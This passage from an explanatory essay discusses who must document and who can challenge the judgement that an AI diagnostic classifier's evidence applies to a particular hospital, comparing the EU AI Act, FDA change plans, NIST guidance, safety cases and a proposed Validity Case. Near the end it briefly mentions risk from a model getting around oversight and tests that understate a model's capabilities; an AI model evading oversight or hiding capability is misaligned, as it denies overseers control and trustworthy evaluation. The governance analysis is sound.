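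Scientists could try to keep values out by reporting only probabilities and leaving the decisions to others, an approach philosophers usually associate with Richard Jeffrey's 1956 reply to Rudner. A vendor could report an 80% chance of a match and let each hospital choose its own threshold. Johnson objects that confining programs to this role would make them far less useful, since people often want them to replace or support human decisions. The vendor also has to choose which data to collect and which errors to count before it can arrive at the 80%.

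Even so, the division helps the regional hospital. Its radiologists can argue about the 80% with evidence about scanners and patients, and its managers and patients can argue about the 90% by discussing how much harm a missed pneumonia does. A director who badly needs to save money has a reason to accept a lower threshold, but her need is not evidence that a match is more likely.

### Who writes the judgement down, and who can dispute it?

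The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a written uniformity judgement. Mukundan and colleagues point to its duties on risk management, testing, data quality, human oversight and accuracy for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 10 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to state its assumptions about what its data measure and represent. The data must also be representative enough for the intended purpose and, where that purpose requires it, take account of the geographical and other features of the setting. After the sale, the provider must keep collecting and analysing information about the system's performance. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. The later date is for AI in products that other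 EU safety laws already cover, which would normally include a diagnostic classifier.

Under these rules the provider makes the judgement, and authorities can challenge it. But the provider writes about the kind of hospital it has in mind. A hospital that uses the system must follow the instructions, monitor how the system works and, if it controls the input data, ensure that they suit the system's purpose. The Act doesn't clearly require anyone to compare the city hospital with this particular regional one.

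The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses changes to the model itself. Guidance that it finalised in December 2024 lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future updates when it applies to sell an AI-based medical device. The plan describes the intended changes, the tests that each new version must pass, and the likely benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The manufacturer therefore states in advance what evidence will justify treating the new version like the old one. In September 2025 the agency also asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of such devices in use, including how to detect a decline, but the request imposed no duty on anyone.

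The American standards institute NIST has voluntary guidance that covers more of the hospital's question. According to Mukundan and colleagues, NIST asks organisations to demonstrate a system's validity before deployment, and recommends that they document their assumptions, consult experts in the field, and respond when people use the system outside the conditions it was tested in.

Safety engineers put the whole argument in one document, called a safety case. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers became interested in them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer therefore has to describe the context and explain why the evidence applies there, which makes the uniformity judgement part of the argument.

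*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. The simplest argument it discusses is that the system is totally unable to cause one. Suppose a developer supports this with tests in which the model fails at every dangerous task. The argument then needs the premise that nobody will get better results from the model later, with more time or better tools. A reviewer can check whether the developer has stated this premise and, if so, try to refute it.

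A similar premise, that the tests resemble real use, proved false for OpenAI's long-task model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's existing tests had not captured failures that it noticed after people had started using the model internally. It adds that an evaluation is most useful if it reflects the distribution and length of the tasks in real deployment.

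In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published in September 2026, Lehane (2026) says that OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements that depend on a model's capabilities, and that it will support state laws in the meantime. Such requirements would rely on tests to establish what a model can do, so somebody would still have to judge whether the tests resemble the model's actual use. OpenAI already assesses severe risks under Californian and EU law. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* applies these assessments to covered models it has released, but to internally deployed ones only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

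| | Must someone write the judgement down? | Who makes it? | Who can challenge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, for the intended kind of setting | The provider | Authorities, and for many medical devices an outside assessor |
| FDA plan for changes | Yes, for updates in the plan | The manufacturer | The FDA, before it accepts the plan |
| NIST guidance | No, but NIST recommends it | The organisation | Nobody has a right to |
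| Safety case | Yes, for the stated context | Usually the developer | Anyone a law, contract or developer gives that role |

The last column hardly includes patients or the radiologists who would be the first to notice a problem. Mukundan and colleagues propose a document called a Validity Case that would give affected people a larger role. An institution would state the exact claim behind its decisions, the evidence for it and the limits of its use, and would submit all this to independent review. It would also say in advance what it would do if the justification failed, such as restricting the use, collecting more evidence, withdrawing the claim or reconsidering past decisions.

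For the regional hospital, the last of these could mean recalling every patient whose X-ray the classifier cleared since the last good monthly sample, which is possible only if the hospital has kept a list of those patients.
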